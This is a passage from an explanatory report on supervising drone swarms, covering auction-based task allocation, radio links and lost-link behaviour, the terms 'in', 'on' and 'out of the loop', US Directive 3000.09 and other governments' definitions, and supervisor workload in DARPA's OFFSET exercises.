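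Suppose that B's engine fails just after the auction, before any aircraft has moved far. The other three bid for its areas. A wins area 2 with a bid of 6 km, against 24 from C and 40 from D. It then wins area 3 with a bid of 11 km, against 13 from C and 29 from D. A now flies 19 km, C still flies 3 km and D 7 km, for a total of 29 km. A central planner told to minimise the total distance would choose the same plan. If told to finish as early as possible, it would give area 3 to C, which would cut the longest route from 19 km to 16 km but raise the total to 31 km. The supervisor therefore has to specify in the order what to minimise, whichever method the swarm uses.

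Bidding took more messages than central planning would have. If each aircraft broadcasts only its lowest bid, the six rounds take 24 broadcasts and the repair takes six more. A planner would need four position reports and would send out four routes. Scharre expects central control to need more bandwidth. That would probably be true if the planner had to study video from every aircraft to decide where to search, but here it needed only their positions.

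The advantage of central planning also shrinks as the problem grows. With 20 aircraft and 40 areas, there are more than 10⁵² ways to divide the areas among the aircraft, so a central planner also has to take shortcuts. *CC-OPI* (2026), a paper on dividing tasks among drones with poor communications, attributes researchers' move away from central planning to this problem and to the planner being a single point of failure.

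Real bidding systems also have to cope with messages that never arrive. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) combined bidding with a procedure for reaching agreement. Each vehicle records the winning bids it has received and compares its record with the others' until they match. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) tested a later version in a simulation with four robots and ten targets. When every message arrived, the robots produced a complete plan without conflicts in all 100 trials, and the plan stayed unchanged in 98. When half of the messages went missing, they produced such a plan in 35 trials, and it stayed unchanged in nine.

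Two other methods succeeded in all 100 trials even at that rate of loss. In one, each robot solves the whole problem itself, as a central planner would, and carries out its own part. But all the robots had the same starting information and stood still while they planned, so their plans were unlikely to differ. When they were moving and could miss reports of finished targets, robots using this method made an average of 1.7 unnecessary visits per mission under degraded communication.

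Failure to agree did not ruin the missions, however. In the moving trials, losing 40 per cent of messages lengthened the busiest robot's journey by only about 11 per cent under the method with the shortest routes. The robots kept replanning, so a bad assignment often led only to a detour. Lost messages could do more harm in real use, because Lott and Honary exempted the messages that prevent collisions from loss.

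### What the radio links carry

A swarm has two kinds of radio link. The link to the operator, which a single drone also needs, often covers a long distance. The links between members are usually shorter and carry small, frequent messages, such as positions, bids for tasks and reports of finished tasks. Either kind can fail while the other still works.

If every drone communicates with every other, a group of *n* drones has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 communicating pairs. Four drones make six pairs, ten make 45 and a hundred make 4,950. If each drone in a group of a hundred sends every other drone a separate message once a second, the network carries 9,900 messages a second. Broadcasting reduces this to 100 transmissions a second, since every drone in range can receive the same one, but each drone still has to process 99 messages and the transmissions compete for the same frequencies. If each drone communicates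 only with its six neighbours, a hundred drones make 300 pairs instead of 4,950.

The extra members that create this traffic may also bring little benefit. In Lott and Honary's simulations with ten targets, adding robots beyond about four on the smallest map, or nine to fourteen on the largest, did little to shorten the mission.

Most drones in a large group can't reach all the others directly. In a mesh network, they pass on each other's messages, so an aircraft behind a hill can reach the operator through one flying above the hill. Zieliński (2021), in *Factors Determining a Drone Swarm Employment in Military Operations*, suggests including drones that specialise in relaying messages, offering alternative channels and detecting jamming. However, every relay adds some delay, and a relay that carries many messages can become as critical as a central planner.

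Suppose that each radio in the river search reaches 20 km. A can reach B, B can reach C, and C can reach D, but A and C are 29 km apart, too far to connect directly. When B crashes, the group loses a searcher and the relay between A and C, so the repair auction can't take place as described. A receives nothing from C or D. If it treats silent drones as lost, it takes over all six areas and plans a 50 km flight. C and D likewise divide all six areas between them, for another 40 km. The group now plans to fly 90 km instead of 29 km and to search everything twice, at least until the two parts come back into range and compare their lists.

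A simpler auction can limit dependence on the network. *Decentralized dynamic task allocation for UAVs with limited communication range* (2018) has the aircraft bid for each task separately and at the same time, because they can't all reach each other. In the river example, this would have divided the tasks the same way as six rounds of bidding. But when several tasks lie close to one aircraft, it may win them all, because it bids on each task without accounting for the others.

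Delay matters more for some messages than for others. An aircraft flying at 25 metres a second covers 50 metres in two seconds, so a position report two seconds old is nearly useless for avoiding a collision but adequate for dividing up a river among the aircraft. This is a good reason to handle collision avoidance on board each aircraft and use the network only to divide the work.

Computing also adds delay. On Lott and Honary's laptop, the auction method took about 87 milliseconds to plan ten targets in advance but more than five minutes to plan fifty, including repeated checks that the plan had settled. When the robots planned only two targets ahead and bid again as they moved, computing for an entire fifty-target mission took about a quarter of a second.

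Jamming drowns out the signal at the receiver, so its effect depends on where the jammer is. A jammer near the aircraft may block the supervisor's orders while the video still gets through, so the supervisor can see what is happening but can't stop it. A jammer near the control station may block the video while the orders still get through.

Radio signals also weaken with the square of the distance in open air, so a drone receives a neighbour 500 metres away 400 times as strongly as an identical transmitter 10 km away. A ground station can make up some of the difference with more power and a better antenna, but the drones may well go on coordinating with each other after losing contact with their supervisor.

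Zieliński claims both that a swarm is prone to electronic disruption because it needs continuous communication and that interference with a large swarm "will not bring the desired effects". These claims are hard to reconcile for a single design, but each can be true of a different one. Jamming can disrupt a swarm that divides its work by radio, but it has much less effect on one whose members react to what they see. Scharre prefers a swarm that uses bandwidth while it is available and decides locally when it is not.

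A swarm can reduce the load on the operator's link by sending conclusions instead of raw data. In CODE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA for areas with poor communications, the vehicles sent recommended actions to a supervisor, who could approve them, reject them or ask for more information. A recommendation takes far less bandwidth than several video feeds, but it also gives the supervisor less information to judge it by. The supervisor's approval still can't reach the vehicles if the link fails completely.

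### What the swarm does when the supervisor's link fails

Someone has to decide before launch what the aircraft will do if they lose contact with the supervisor. There are four basic choices.

| Programmed response | In the river search | What is left to the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Return | All aircraft fly home and leave the remaining areas unsearched | Knowing where the aircraft are going, and resuming control when contact returns |
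| Hold | Each aircraft circles where it is | Resuming control if contact returns before fuel runs low |
| Continue the assigned task | Each aircraft searches its own areas and then flies home | Knowing what the aircraft should be doing, without being able to change it |
| Continue and choose new tasks | The aircraft also divide up the areas of any that drop out | Only the limits set before contact was lost |

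Returning home preserves the most control but gets the least work done, and it lets an opponent turn back a whole swarm by jamming one link. Holding gains time, but only while fuel lasts. An aircraft with 40 minutes of fuel that is ten minutes from home can circle for at most 30 minutes, so it needs a second instruction for what to do after that.

The two options that continue the mission differ in what the supervisor can predict. Suppose a rescue helicopter enters area 3 after contact is lost. If the aircraft stick to their assigned tasks, the supervisor can't call B away but can warn the helicopter crew to expect it. If they also choose new tasks, A, B or C could arrive, at a time that depends on bids the supervisor never received. The difference is more serious for armed systems. US policy bars a semi-autonomous weapon that has lost its link from selecting targets that an operator had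 not already selected.

A supervisor who is on the loop while the link works is therefore out of the loop when it fails, unless the aircraft stop the activity being supervised. A time limit can shorten the period without supervision. The supervisor might authorise the search for ten minutes at a time, with each aircraft turning for home unless it receives a renewal. The supervisor can then stop the search by withholding the renewal, but an opponent can also stop it by jamming the link.

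Zieliński considers emergent coordination with full autonomy desirable for military swarms, but also wants people to exercise the decision to use a swarm "constantly during the mission". Both are possible while the link works, but a designer has to give up one of them when the link is lost.

Enloe proposes a more workable combination, in which every swarm remains steerable in flight but each drone can also manage without outside help. An aircraft with a map, an altimeter and inertial navigation, which estimates position from the aircraft's own movements, can fly to a place and back without GPS or further instructions, within some margin of error. This makes all four responses safer, since even an aircraft programmed to return has to find its way home, but it doesn't settle which response to choose.

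### Central command with decentralised execution

Armed forces faced a version of this problem long before they had drones. Their solution resembles the one Arquilla and Ronfeldt proposed, in which pods would act on a commander's aim without waiting for orders. Enloe describes the US Air Force's approach as centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution, and argues that its swarms should use the same approach. By this standard, a drone light show is a poor model for a military swarm, because a central system directs every drone's movements.

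Scharre's example is the Normandy landings of 1944. The airdrop scattered the Allied paratroopers and wrecked their detailed plans, but it left small groups all around the German forces, who found them nearly impossible to counter. The paratroopers could act without new orders because they already knew roughly what they were there to do.

The analogy with military command holds best for the mechanics. Like a commander, the supervisor of the river search sets the aim and lets others work out the routes. Both can set boundaries in advance, but they cannot correct mistakes when communications fail. UNIDIR compares a drone's library of behaviours to a military unit's standard operating procedures, which make the response to an unexpected event somewhat predictable.

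It holds less well for the aim itself. In 2020, UNIDIR considered it unreasonable to expect robots to carry out an order such as "take that hill". They could follow simpler orders, such as going to an area and looking for red objects, if someone had programmed what counted as a red object. Software now interprets ordinary language much better, but understanding an order's wording is only part of the difficulty. A paratrooper who finds that the bridge he was sent to capture has already been destroyed can ask himself why his commander wanted it. Aircraft A will search area 2 even if everyone there has plainly been evacuated, unless somebody anticipated that case.

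Human subordinates also differ from each other, so if one platoon leader misreads an order, the next may not. Drones that run the same software and receive similar sensor data are likely to make the same mistake, so a large swarm offers less protection against bad judgement than against enemy fire. All four aircraft in the river search used the same short-sighted bidding rule, and adding a fifth with that rule would not have fixed the problem.

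Command above a decentralised swarm may still be centralised. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) warns that new technology may concentrate command at the political or strategic level and bypass the staff who would normally advise on it. A network that lets a captain direct forty drones can also let a general do so. The swarm's software makes many of the smaller decisions that intermediate officers in a conventional squadron would make as events unfolded, following rules that its developers wrote long before the mission. Execution is decentralised in that each aircraft does its own calculations, but a single team may have written the rules they all follow.

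## In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

A person who supervises a swarm makes only the decisions that its software leaves to them. The phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe that person's role in a particular decision. In military writing, the decision is usually whether to use force, but the phrases can also apply to choosing a route or pointing a camera.

### Where the phrases came from

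Engineers used "man in the loop" long before anyone applied it to drones. It described a control system whose feedback loop included a person, such as a flight simulator with a pilot at the controls. The phrase later spread to weapons such as television-guided bombs, which a crew member steered by watching the picture from a camera in the bomb's nose.

"On the loop" is a newer term. An early official use is in the US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009–2047*, published in 2009. The plan predicted that computers would shorten the cycle of observing, deciding and acting to a tiny fraction of a second. Nobody can approve each step at that speed, and the plan predicted that people would increasingly move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", monitoring how machines carried out certain decisions.

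In 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report arguing for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* defines all three terms. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both by itself, but an operator supervises it and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do both without any human input. The report also counts an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the weapon is effectively out of the loop.

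These definitions combine three separate questions.

| Question | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the target? | A person, or software whose choice a person must approve | The system | The system |
| What does force need? | A person's yes | Only the absence of a no | Neither |
| Can a person still intervene? | Always before approval, but afterwards only with some weapons | Yes, if the link works and there is time | No, or nobody is watching |

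An easy way to tell "in" from "on" is to ask what happens if the operator does nothing. At the highest setting in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, an operator who looked away during the 30-second veto period would have let the attack go ahead, so the operator was on the loop. An operator in the loop would have had to order the attack, so looking away would have prevented it.

People still make some of the decisions behind an attack when they are "out of the loop". According to the 2022 CSIS commentary *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the Israeli Harpy drone can circle over a region for up to nine hours, waiting for a signal that matches its library of enemy radars, and then attack the source. People choose the region, the launch time and the contents of the library, but not the particular radar that the drone hits. The Harpy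 has been able to do this since the early 1990s, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article in the online law and security journal Just Security.

### The American categories

Two days after Human Rights Watch published its report, the US Department of Defense issued its own categories in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The department replaced it in January 2023 with a revision of the same title. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision to reporters, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

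The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". To engage a target is to use force against it. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system designed to let the operator step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, choose when to fire and steer the weapon in, as long as the operator still decides what to attack.

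Target selection therefore determines a weapon's category, and automating its other control loops does not change that category. CSIS gives the example of a Pentagon official who wanted future hypersonic weapons to use AI to "optimize flight characteristics". A missile that did so would still be semi-autonomous if a person chose its target. The definitions also do not require machine learning. The Harpy counts as an autonomous weapon even though its software is decades old.

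The two versions differ on several points that matter for swarms.

| Matter | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Name for supervised weapons | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" |
| Meaning of "specific target group" | No definition | A discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a type of tank |
| Limits on an attack | The time that commander and operator intended | Also the area and other constraints that they intended |
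| Lost communications | A separate rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | No separate rule |
| Supervised defence that needs no senior review | Defence of crewed installations and platforms | Also defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles, and defence by weapons sited elsewhere on a network |

The switch from "human" to "operator" changes little, because both versions define an operator as a person, so software can't count as the operator of another machine.

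### Lost communications, human judgment and senior review

The 2012 version required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms so that they would not select and engage any new target if they lost contact with their operators. A drone could finish attacking a truck that an authorised person had already selected, but it couldn't then find and attack another. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, in which quadcopters attacked airfields deep inside Russia, seems to have followed roughly this pattern. Just Security reports that operators picked the final targets on their screens and that the drones could adjust their flight paths if they then lost the signal.

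The 2023 version omits this explicit rule for engineers, but the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still has much the same effect. If a drone loses its link and picks a new truck by itself, it is no longer engaging only targets that an operator selected. A drone designed to do that is an autonomous weapon, and its developers need senior approval unless an exemption applies.

Neither version specifies what a supervised autonomous weapon must do when its supervisor's link fails. A weapon counts as "operator-supervised" if it was designed to let an operator intervene, so a swarm can keep that label even while jamming prevents any supervision. The 2023 version requires developers to limit the consequences of failures, including those caused by jamming and degraded communications, but it lets developers decide whether a swarm that loses its link should stop, return or carry on.

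Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains this as broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Nobody has to steer it or approve each shot. The primer quotes a 2018 US government paper saying that the appropriate level can vary between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. According to Just Security, US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate. A commander who chooses the weapon, time and area may therefore satisfy the requirement without seeing the individual target, though critics dispute whether that is enough morally or legally.

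The directive's main safeguard is a two-stage review. Under the 2023 version, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three must approve it again before the military uses it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. At the first review, they check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for the risk to anything that is not a target. At the second, they look for evidence from realistic tests, including tests against possible enemy countermeasures, and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it acts in unintended ways. Each stage includes a legal review.

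Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review. Supervised weapons that protect bases, crewed platforms or deployed uncrewed vehicles are also exempt if they target equipment and not people. For bases and crewed platforms, the exemption covers only defence against attacks that leave little time to react or involve too many incoming weapons to handle one by one. Non-lethal measures against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic attack, are exempt too. A swarm that shoots down drones approaching a base could therefore skip the senior review if its operator can stop it, but the same swarm would need approval to seek out and attack tanks.

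It is hard to judge from public evidence how well the review works. CSIS reported in 2022 that no part of the department had tried to take a weapon through it, and saw this as proof of how demanding it was. It could also mean that developers kept their designs inside the exempt categories. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, but a law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service. Through 2029, Congress also requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

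### How the phrases map onto the directive

The Congressional Research Service pairs each phrase with one of the directive's categories. Semi-autonomous weapons are "human in the loop", supervised autonomous weapons are "human on the loop", and weapons that need no further human intervention are "human out of the loop", or fully autonomous. Just Security pairs the first two the same way but calls the match rough.

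One reason for the caution is that the directive's categories overlap. Under the directive, a supervised weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon, whereas "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are alternatives. Calling a weapon "autonomous" in the American sense therefore doesn't show whether anyone is supervising it. "In the loop" also suggests that a human approves each attack separately, but an operator who selects a formation of ten tanks may authorise ten attacks with one decision.

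CSIS pointed out in 2022 that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy, and the 2023 version of the directive doesn't use it either. Yet senior officers believed that the policy required a human in the loop. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that "you have to have a human within the decision cycle at some point" to authorise an attack. Two months later, General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said that current policy had a similar requirement for lethal force against people. CSIS called Pelini "simply wrong" and noted that the directive exempted some of the uses he was working on from senior review. An engineer who mistakenly believes that the law requires a human in the loop may not build a defence that the policy allows.

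The phrase has since appeared in an official US text with a different meaning. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, and envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It seems to define being in the loop by who initiates the action, whereas under Human Rights Watch's definition a human would still be in the loop if software initiated an attack and then waited for approval.

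A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". On its own, that claim can be true even if nobody approves individual shots, because sending a weapon into an area is also an operational decision. The official also said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike" targets. That denial covers only AI, but the directive also counts weapons with simpler software as autonomous if they select and engage targets by themselves.

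### Testing the terms on four weapons

Four cases show how much depends on details that the labels leave out.

| Weapon | Who selects the target? | What does force need? | Can a person still intervene? | Loop phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fire-and-forget" missile fired at a chosen target | A person | A yes at launch | Not after launch | In |
| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode | The gun | The absence of a no | Yes, for a few seconds | On |
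| Drone that chooses a target inside a human-drawn area | The drone | A yes, if it waits for approval | Only with a working link and enough time | In, on or out |
| Swarm given an area and a target type | The swarm | A yes, if it waits for approval | Only if a stop order reaches the drones in time | In, on or out |

Suppose a crew selects a truck 10 km away and launches a fire-and-forget missile, which homes in without further instructions. At 250 metres a second, the missile takes 40 seconds to arrive, and the crew cannot recall it if a bus full of civilians pulls up beside the truck in that time. The weapon still counts as "in the loop" and semi-autonomous because a person chose the truck. An on-the-loop weapon with an abort button would give its operator more control during those 40 seconds, so "in the loop" does not always mean more control than "on the loop".

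Some missiles lock on to their target only after launch. The Department of Defense classes these as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the selected target is the only one in view when the missile's sensor switches on. The label therefore depends partly on where and when the crew fires. In an empty desert, one truck may be the only target the sensor can detect, but on a busy road the missile could lock on to any of several vehicles. The directive does not cover missiles that the crew guides by hand all the way, for instance over a wire.

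The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided ship's gun that fires at missiles just before they hit. In automatic mode, it detects an incoming object, checks whether it meets preset criteria for a threat and, if so, opens fire. The crew can stop the gun, but it doesn't need their approval to fire. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears 6 km away arrives in 20 seconds, and the gun needs some of that time for tracking and firing.

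This use falls into the American operator-supervised category and is the standard example of a defence that needs no senior review. The crew can also set the gun to wait for a command to fire, which puts them in the loop. The hardware is the same in both modes, so calling the Phalanx "an on-the-loop weapon" is incomplete unless the mode is specified. Under the 2023 version, a weapon with both kinds of mode counts as autonomous in deciding whether it needs senior review.

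In September 2026, a Swedish drone chose a target by itself inside an area that a person had drawn. Under the American directive, an area does not count as a specific target group, however small it is. Every weapon must regardless keep its attacks within the area that its commander and operator intend.

Whether the operator is in, on or out of the loop depends on how the drone acts on its choice of target. If it shows the target to the operator and waits for approval, the operator is in the loop for the use of force, even though software found the target. If it attacks unless the operator objects, the operator is on the loop. If there is no communications link, the operator cannot object and is out of the loop from the moment the drone begins to choose. A person may have drawn the search area in any of these cases.

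Suppose an operator orders a swarm to destroy any tank of a particular model inside a certain square on the map. The 2023 version of the American directive covers almost this exact case, since it says that "a particular model of tank or aircraft" does not constitute a specific target group. If the drones attack without further approval, the swarm is therefore an autonomous weapon system. It is also operator-supervised if its design lets somebody stop the attacks in time, but this offensive use needs senior review either way. The 2012 version did not define a target group, so a developer could at least have argued that "the tanks in that square" were one.

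The same swarm becomes semi-autonomous if the operator selects a particular formation of tanks, but this distinction can become unclear during the flight. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm at a formation found by reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to take cover, and it is unclear whether the drones are allowed to search for them individually. If the tanks averaged 30 km/h, each could be up to 10 km from its original position, within a circle of about 314 square kilometres. Other tanks of the same model may also be in that circle, and the drones may be unable to tell which ones the commander selected. The drones would then be searching for a type of tank instead of attacking a selected group, even though nobody had changed the order.

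Neither version of the directive mentions swarms, so it is also unclear whether the "weapon system" is each drone or the whole group. This affects supervision. A single order that stops the entire swarm might satisfy the definition of an operator-supervised weapon, but if one drone in a swarm of ten picks the wrong target, the operator has to call off the other nine attacks as well. To stop only that drone, the operator needs to know which target it has chosen. Both versions do require testing for unanticipated emergent behaviour, which is more likely in a group than in a single aircraft.

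### One system, several loops

The labels are clearer when each describes a single function. Ukraine's Pasika drones fly themselves but strike only on the operator's command. If the operator can redirect them in flight, the operator is on the loop for navigation and in the loop for force. If the drones also avoid each other too quickly for anyone to react, the operator is out of the loop for collision avoidance. Calling the whole system "on-the-loop" would obscure the fact that the drones strike only on command, while calling it "in-the-loop" would suggest that somebody approves every turn.

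A label can also describe what a system could do rather than what its users let it do. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", which implies that they could attack without approval. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision on each attack, according to Just Security. By that account, the Altius is designed to work with an operator on the loop but is used with one in the loop. The difference may be a matter of settings and orders, which an army can change much faster than it can build a new drone.

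Outsiders often can't observe this difference. Just Security recounts the dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that government forces in Libya reportedly used against supply convoys and retreating fighters. A 2021 United Nations report raised the possibility that the drones had attacked without a data link to their operators, and some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out the strikes. Photographs of the wreckage could identify the model but not show whether anyone had selected the target.

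### British, NATO and Chinese wording

Other governments draw the line differently, and some apply "autonomous" to far fewer systems. In its 2017 doctrine on uncrewed aircraft, Britain's Ministry of Defence reserved the word for systems that can understand higher-level intent and choose a course of action from it. It called a machine that follows preset rules "automated", however little supervision it needed. The ship's gun would therefore be autonomous under American policy but automated under that British doctrine.

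British policy later put more weight on human involvement. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the system in real time or setting its limits beforehand. The policy is close to the American idea of appropriate human judgment and doesn't require anyone to be on the loop during the attack.

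NATO's 2021 strategy on artificial intelligence includes a principle of "governability", which calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. An on-the-loop weapon fits this description well. But the principle covers every military use of AI, from logistics to weapons, and does not specify how quickly a person must be able to act.

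China's public texts on the subject are submissions to United Nations talks in Geneva, not military doctrine. In 2018, China proposed a very narrow definition of lethal autonomous weapons, covering only those that operate without human intervention throughout the task and that nobody can stop once they have started. An on-the-loop weapon falls outside this definition because a person can stop it. Some out-of-the-loop weapons might fall outside it too, since a designer could include a stop command that nobody is in a position to use.

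A Chinese paper from 2022 distinguishes "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones, which remain under human control and which people can suspend at any time. This distinction emphasizes the third question, whether a person can still intervene, while American policy begins with who selects the target. Two governments could therefore agree to ban "autonomous weapons" but mean almost entirely different weapons by the term.

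### The order to revise the directive

The American definitions may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the Secretary of Defense, to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and to review it every year. In autumn 2026 there was no reliable report of a revised directive, so the 2023 version remains the latest public text. The department must notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days, but that notice need not be public.

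The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. It does not prescribe new categories, but this definition resembles supervision on the loop more than approval in the loop. Monitoring outcomes could also mean learning about a bad attack afterwards and correcting the software. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability for the use of AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

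A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the secretary about the risks of a rapid revision. He was concerned that weaker testing or review could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces or civilians in host countries. The United States could lose its bases or overflight rights after such an incident, which would give an adversary a reason to cause one by tampering with a hastily fielded weapon. He asked the secretary to say by 26 June how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, what safeguards would protect civilians, and whether the department had briefed its allies on autonomous weapons in their territory.

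Gallego's questions cover autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets, but he did not call for a human in the loop. Covering all three is sensible because a person who approves a bad recommendation can cause the same friendly-fire incident as a machine acting alone.

Just Security argues for clearer definitions without a wholesale rewrite. It says the Pentagon should state how tightly an operator must define a specific target group, so that a commander knows in advance whether a swarm may pursue tanks that have scattered. It also recommends that the directive cover AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal. An agent might combine reports from many sensors and propose an attack to a commander, and the directive doesn't make clear which category this would fall into. Autonomy may also shift from individual weapons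 to the network that connects them, where definitions of a "weapon system" could miss it.

CSIS has proposed a more specific remedy, which is to count orchestration software as a weapon system if it selects targets. Such software might pick ten trucks and assign one to each of ten drones without a person selecting any of the trucks. Each drone attacks only the truck it was assigned, so it behaves like a semi-autonomous weapon. The software carries no explosive, so it might not count as a weapon system, and the directive applies only to weapon systems.

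On a strict reading, the directive already covers this case. Semi-autonomous weapons may engage only targets that an operator has selected, and an operator must be a person, so drones that take their targets from software don't qualify. But the definition also depends on what the designers intend. The drones may have been classified as semi-autonomous years earlier, when people still chose the targets, and an army could then connect them to new software without altering the drones. Treating the software that chooses targets as a weapon system would subject it to testing and, where no exemption applies, senior review.

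The proposal needs a precise meaning of "select". The 2012 version defined target selection as determining that somebody or something "is to be engaged", which describes a final decision. The 2023 version defines it as identifying a target "for engagement", which could also describe a suggestion. If suggestions count as selection, a map application that marks trucks for an officer to consider might need the same testing as a missile. But a supplier could avoid the senior review by adding a button for the officer to press if only final decisions count.

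## What a supervisor does and how many vehicles one person can handle

Approving a target may take a supervisor only a few seconds. Planning, launching, monitoring and dealing with faults take up far more of a shift and probably do more to limit how many vehicles one person can handle.

DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme held six field exercises at US military training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes how a "swarm commander" on one of the programme's teams directed a mixed group of small aircraft and ground robots through a mock town. The vehicles were commercial models that cost roughly $750 to $3,900 each. The commander wore a virtual reality headset and worked in a room with no view of the vehicles.

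### A mission from start to finish

The supervisor's work begins with setting the goal and its limits. Before each OFFSET mission, the team wrote a plan of "tactics", such as inspecting the outside of a building, surrounding it or exploring its rooms, and grouped them into phases. The commander released each phase by pressing a virtual button. A display for setting the goal and limits has to let the supervisor draw areas and boundaries. A flat map would be enough for the river search, but it can't show the side of a building or its third floor, so the OFFSET commander used a three-dimensional model of the town.

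The supervisor then checks the plan. The display must show which vehicle will do what, by which route and with how much battery to spare. In the river search, it would have shown B's 16 km route beside C's 3 km one, so that the supervisor could question the division of work before take-off. In the OFFSET headset, the plan appeared as a tree above the model, and pointing at part of it highlighted the vehicles and places involved. The missions often mixed real and simulated vehicles, and the commander directed both in the same way. On one shift, the commander loaded a plan meant for simulated vehicles but waited to start it until colleagues confirmed that it wouldn't launch real ones.

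At launch, the supervisor needs to know which vehicles are ready and communicating, and whether anyone is standing near them. In OFFSET, an experimenter sat with the commander and relayed walkie-talkie messages about the launch area. The team released aircraft region by region to reduce the risk of collisions, but large launches still left many vehicles blocking each other's paths. The commander usually gave them time to find a way out. If they stayed stuck, the commander could order a "nudge", which made an aircraft climb before it planned a new route.

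While the vehicles work, the supervisor mostly watches for exceptions. The OFFSET display kept a running count of aircraft and ground robots, listed the tactics in progress and announced failures aloud. Pointing at a vehicle brought up its type, battery level, current task and whether its data were up to date. The last item matters because a drone that has lost contact can stay on the map at its last known position and appear to be working normally. On 17 November 2021, position data stopped reaching the commander's display around the time of a launch in strong wind, and some of the older aircraft began falling. The commander couldn't order the others home until the connection was restored.

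Some vehicles send requests that the supervisor has to approve or refuse. The display then has to show the evidence, the time left and what the vehicle will do if nobody answers. With a supervisor in the loop, the vehicle doesn't act without approval, while with one on the loop it goes ahead unless the supervisor refuses. Supervisors also make requests. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) used a simulation in which operators could ask permission to postpone a strike. The chance of approval fell from near certainty for a request made 15 minutes ahead to zero for one made at the last moment. Each request took five seconds to answer, and the operator couldn't send another in the meantime. An early warning of a clash is therefore more useful than a precise one that comes too late for a request.

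To reassign vehicles, the supervisor needs to see which ones are free, suitable and close, and what work they would leave undone. The OFFSET commander reassigned vehicles whenever the swarm found a clue, for example by sending more of them to a building that might contain an important target.

To abort, the supervisor has to know which vehicles the order covers and which have acknowledged it, because those out of contact will follow their lost-link programming. The display should also show what the abort will undo. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the emergency return button deleted all of an aircraft's remaining targets and waypoints, so an operator who pressed it by mistake had to replan the rest of the flight.

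In OFFSET, recovery went on throughout the mission. The aircraft's batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so some aircraft were returning while others were leaving. Some also came back because a simulated enemy had "neutralised" them, and they could do no more until a medic revived them. For aircraft, the medic was a team member who walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device once enough aircraft had landed. The display therefore had to show whether a drone had finished its task or been neutralised. The commander's workload was the highest of the whole exercise on 16 November, during an attempt to tell these two groups apart and to find out which aircraft were still stuck above the launch area.

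### Orders to the group and orders to its members

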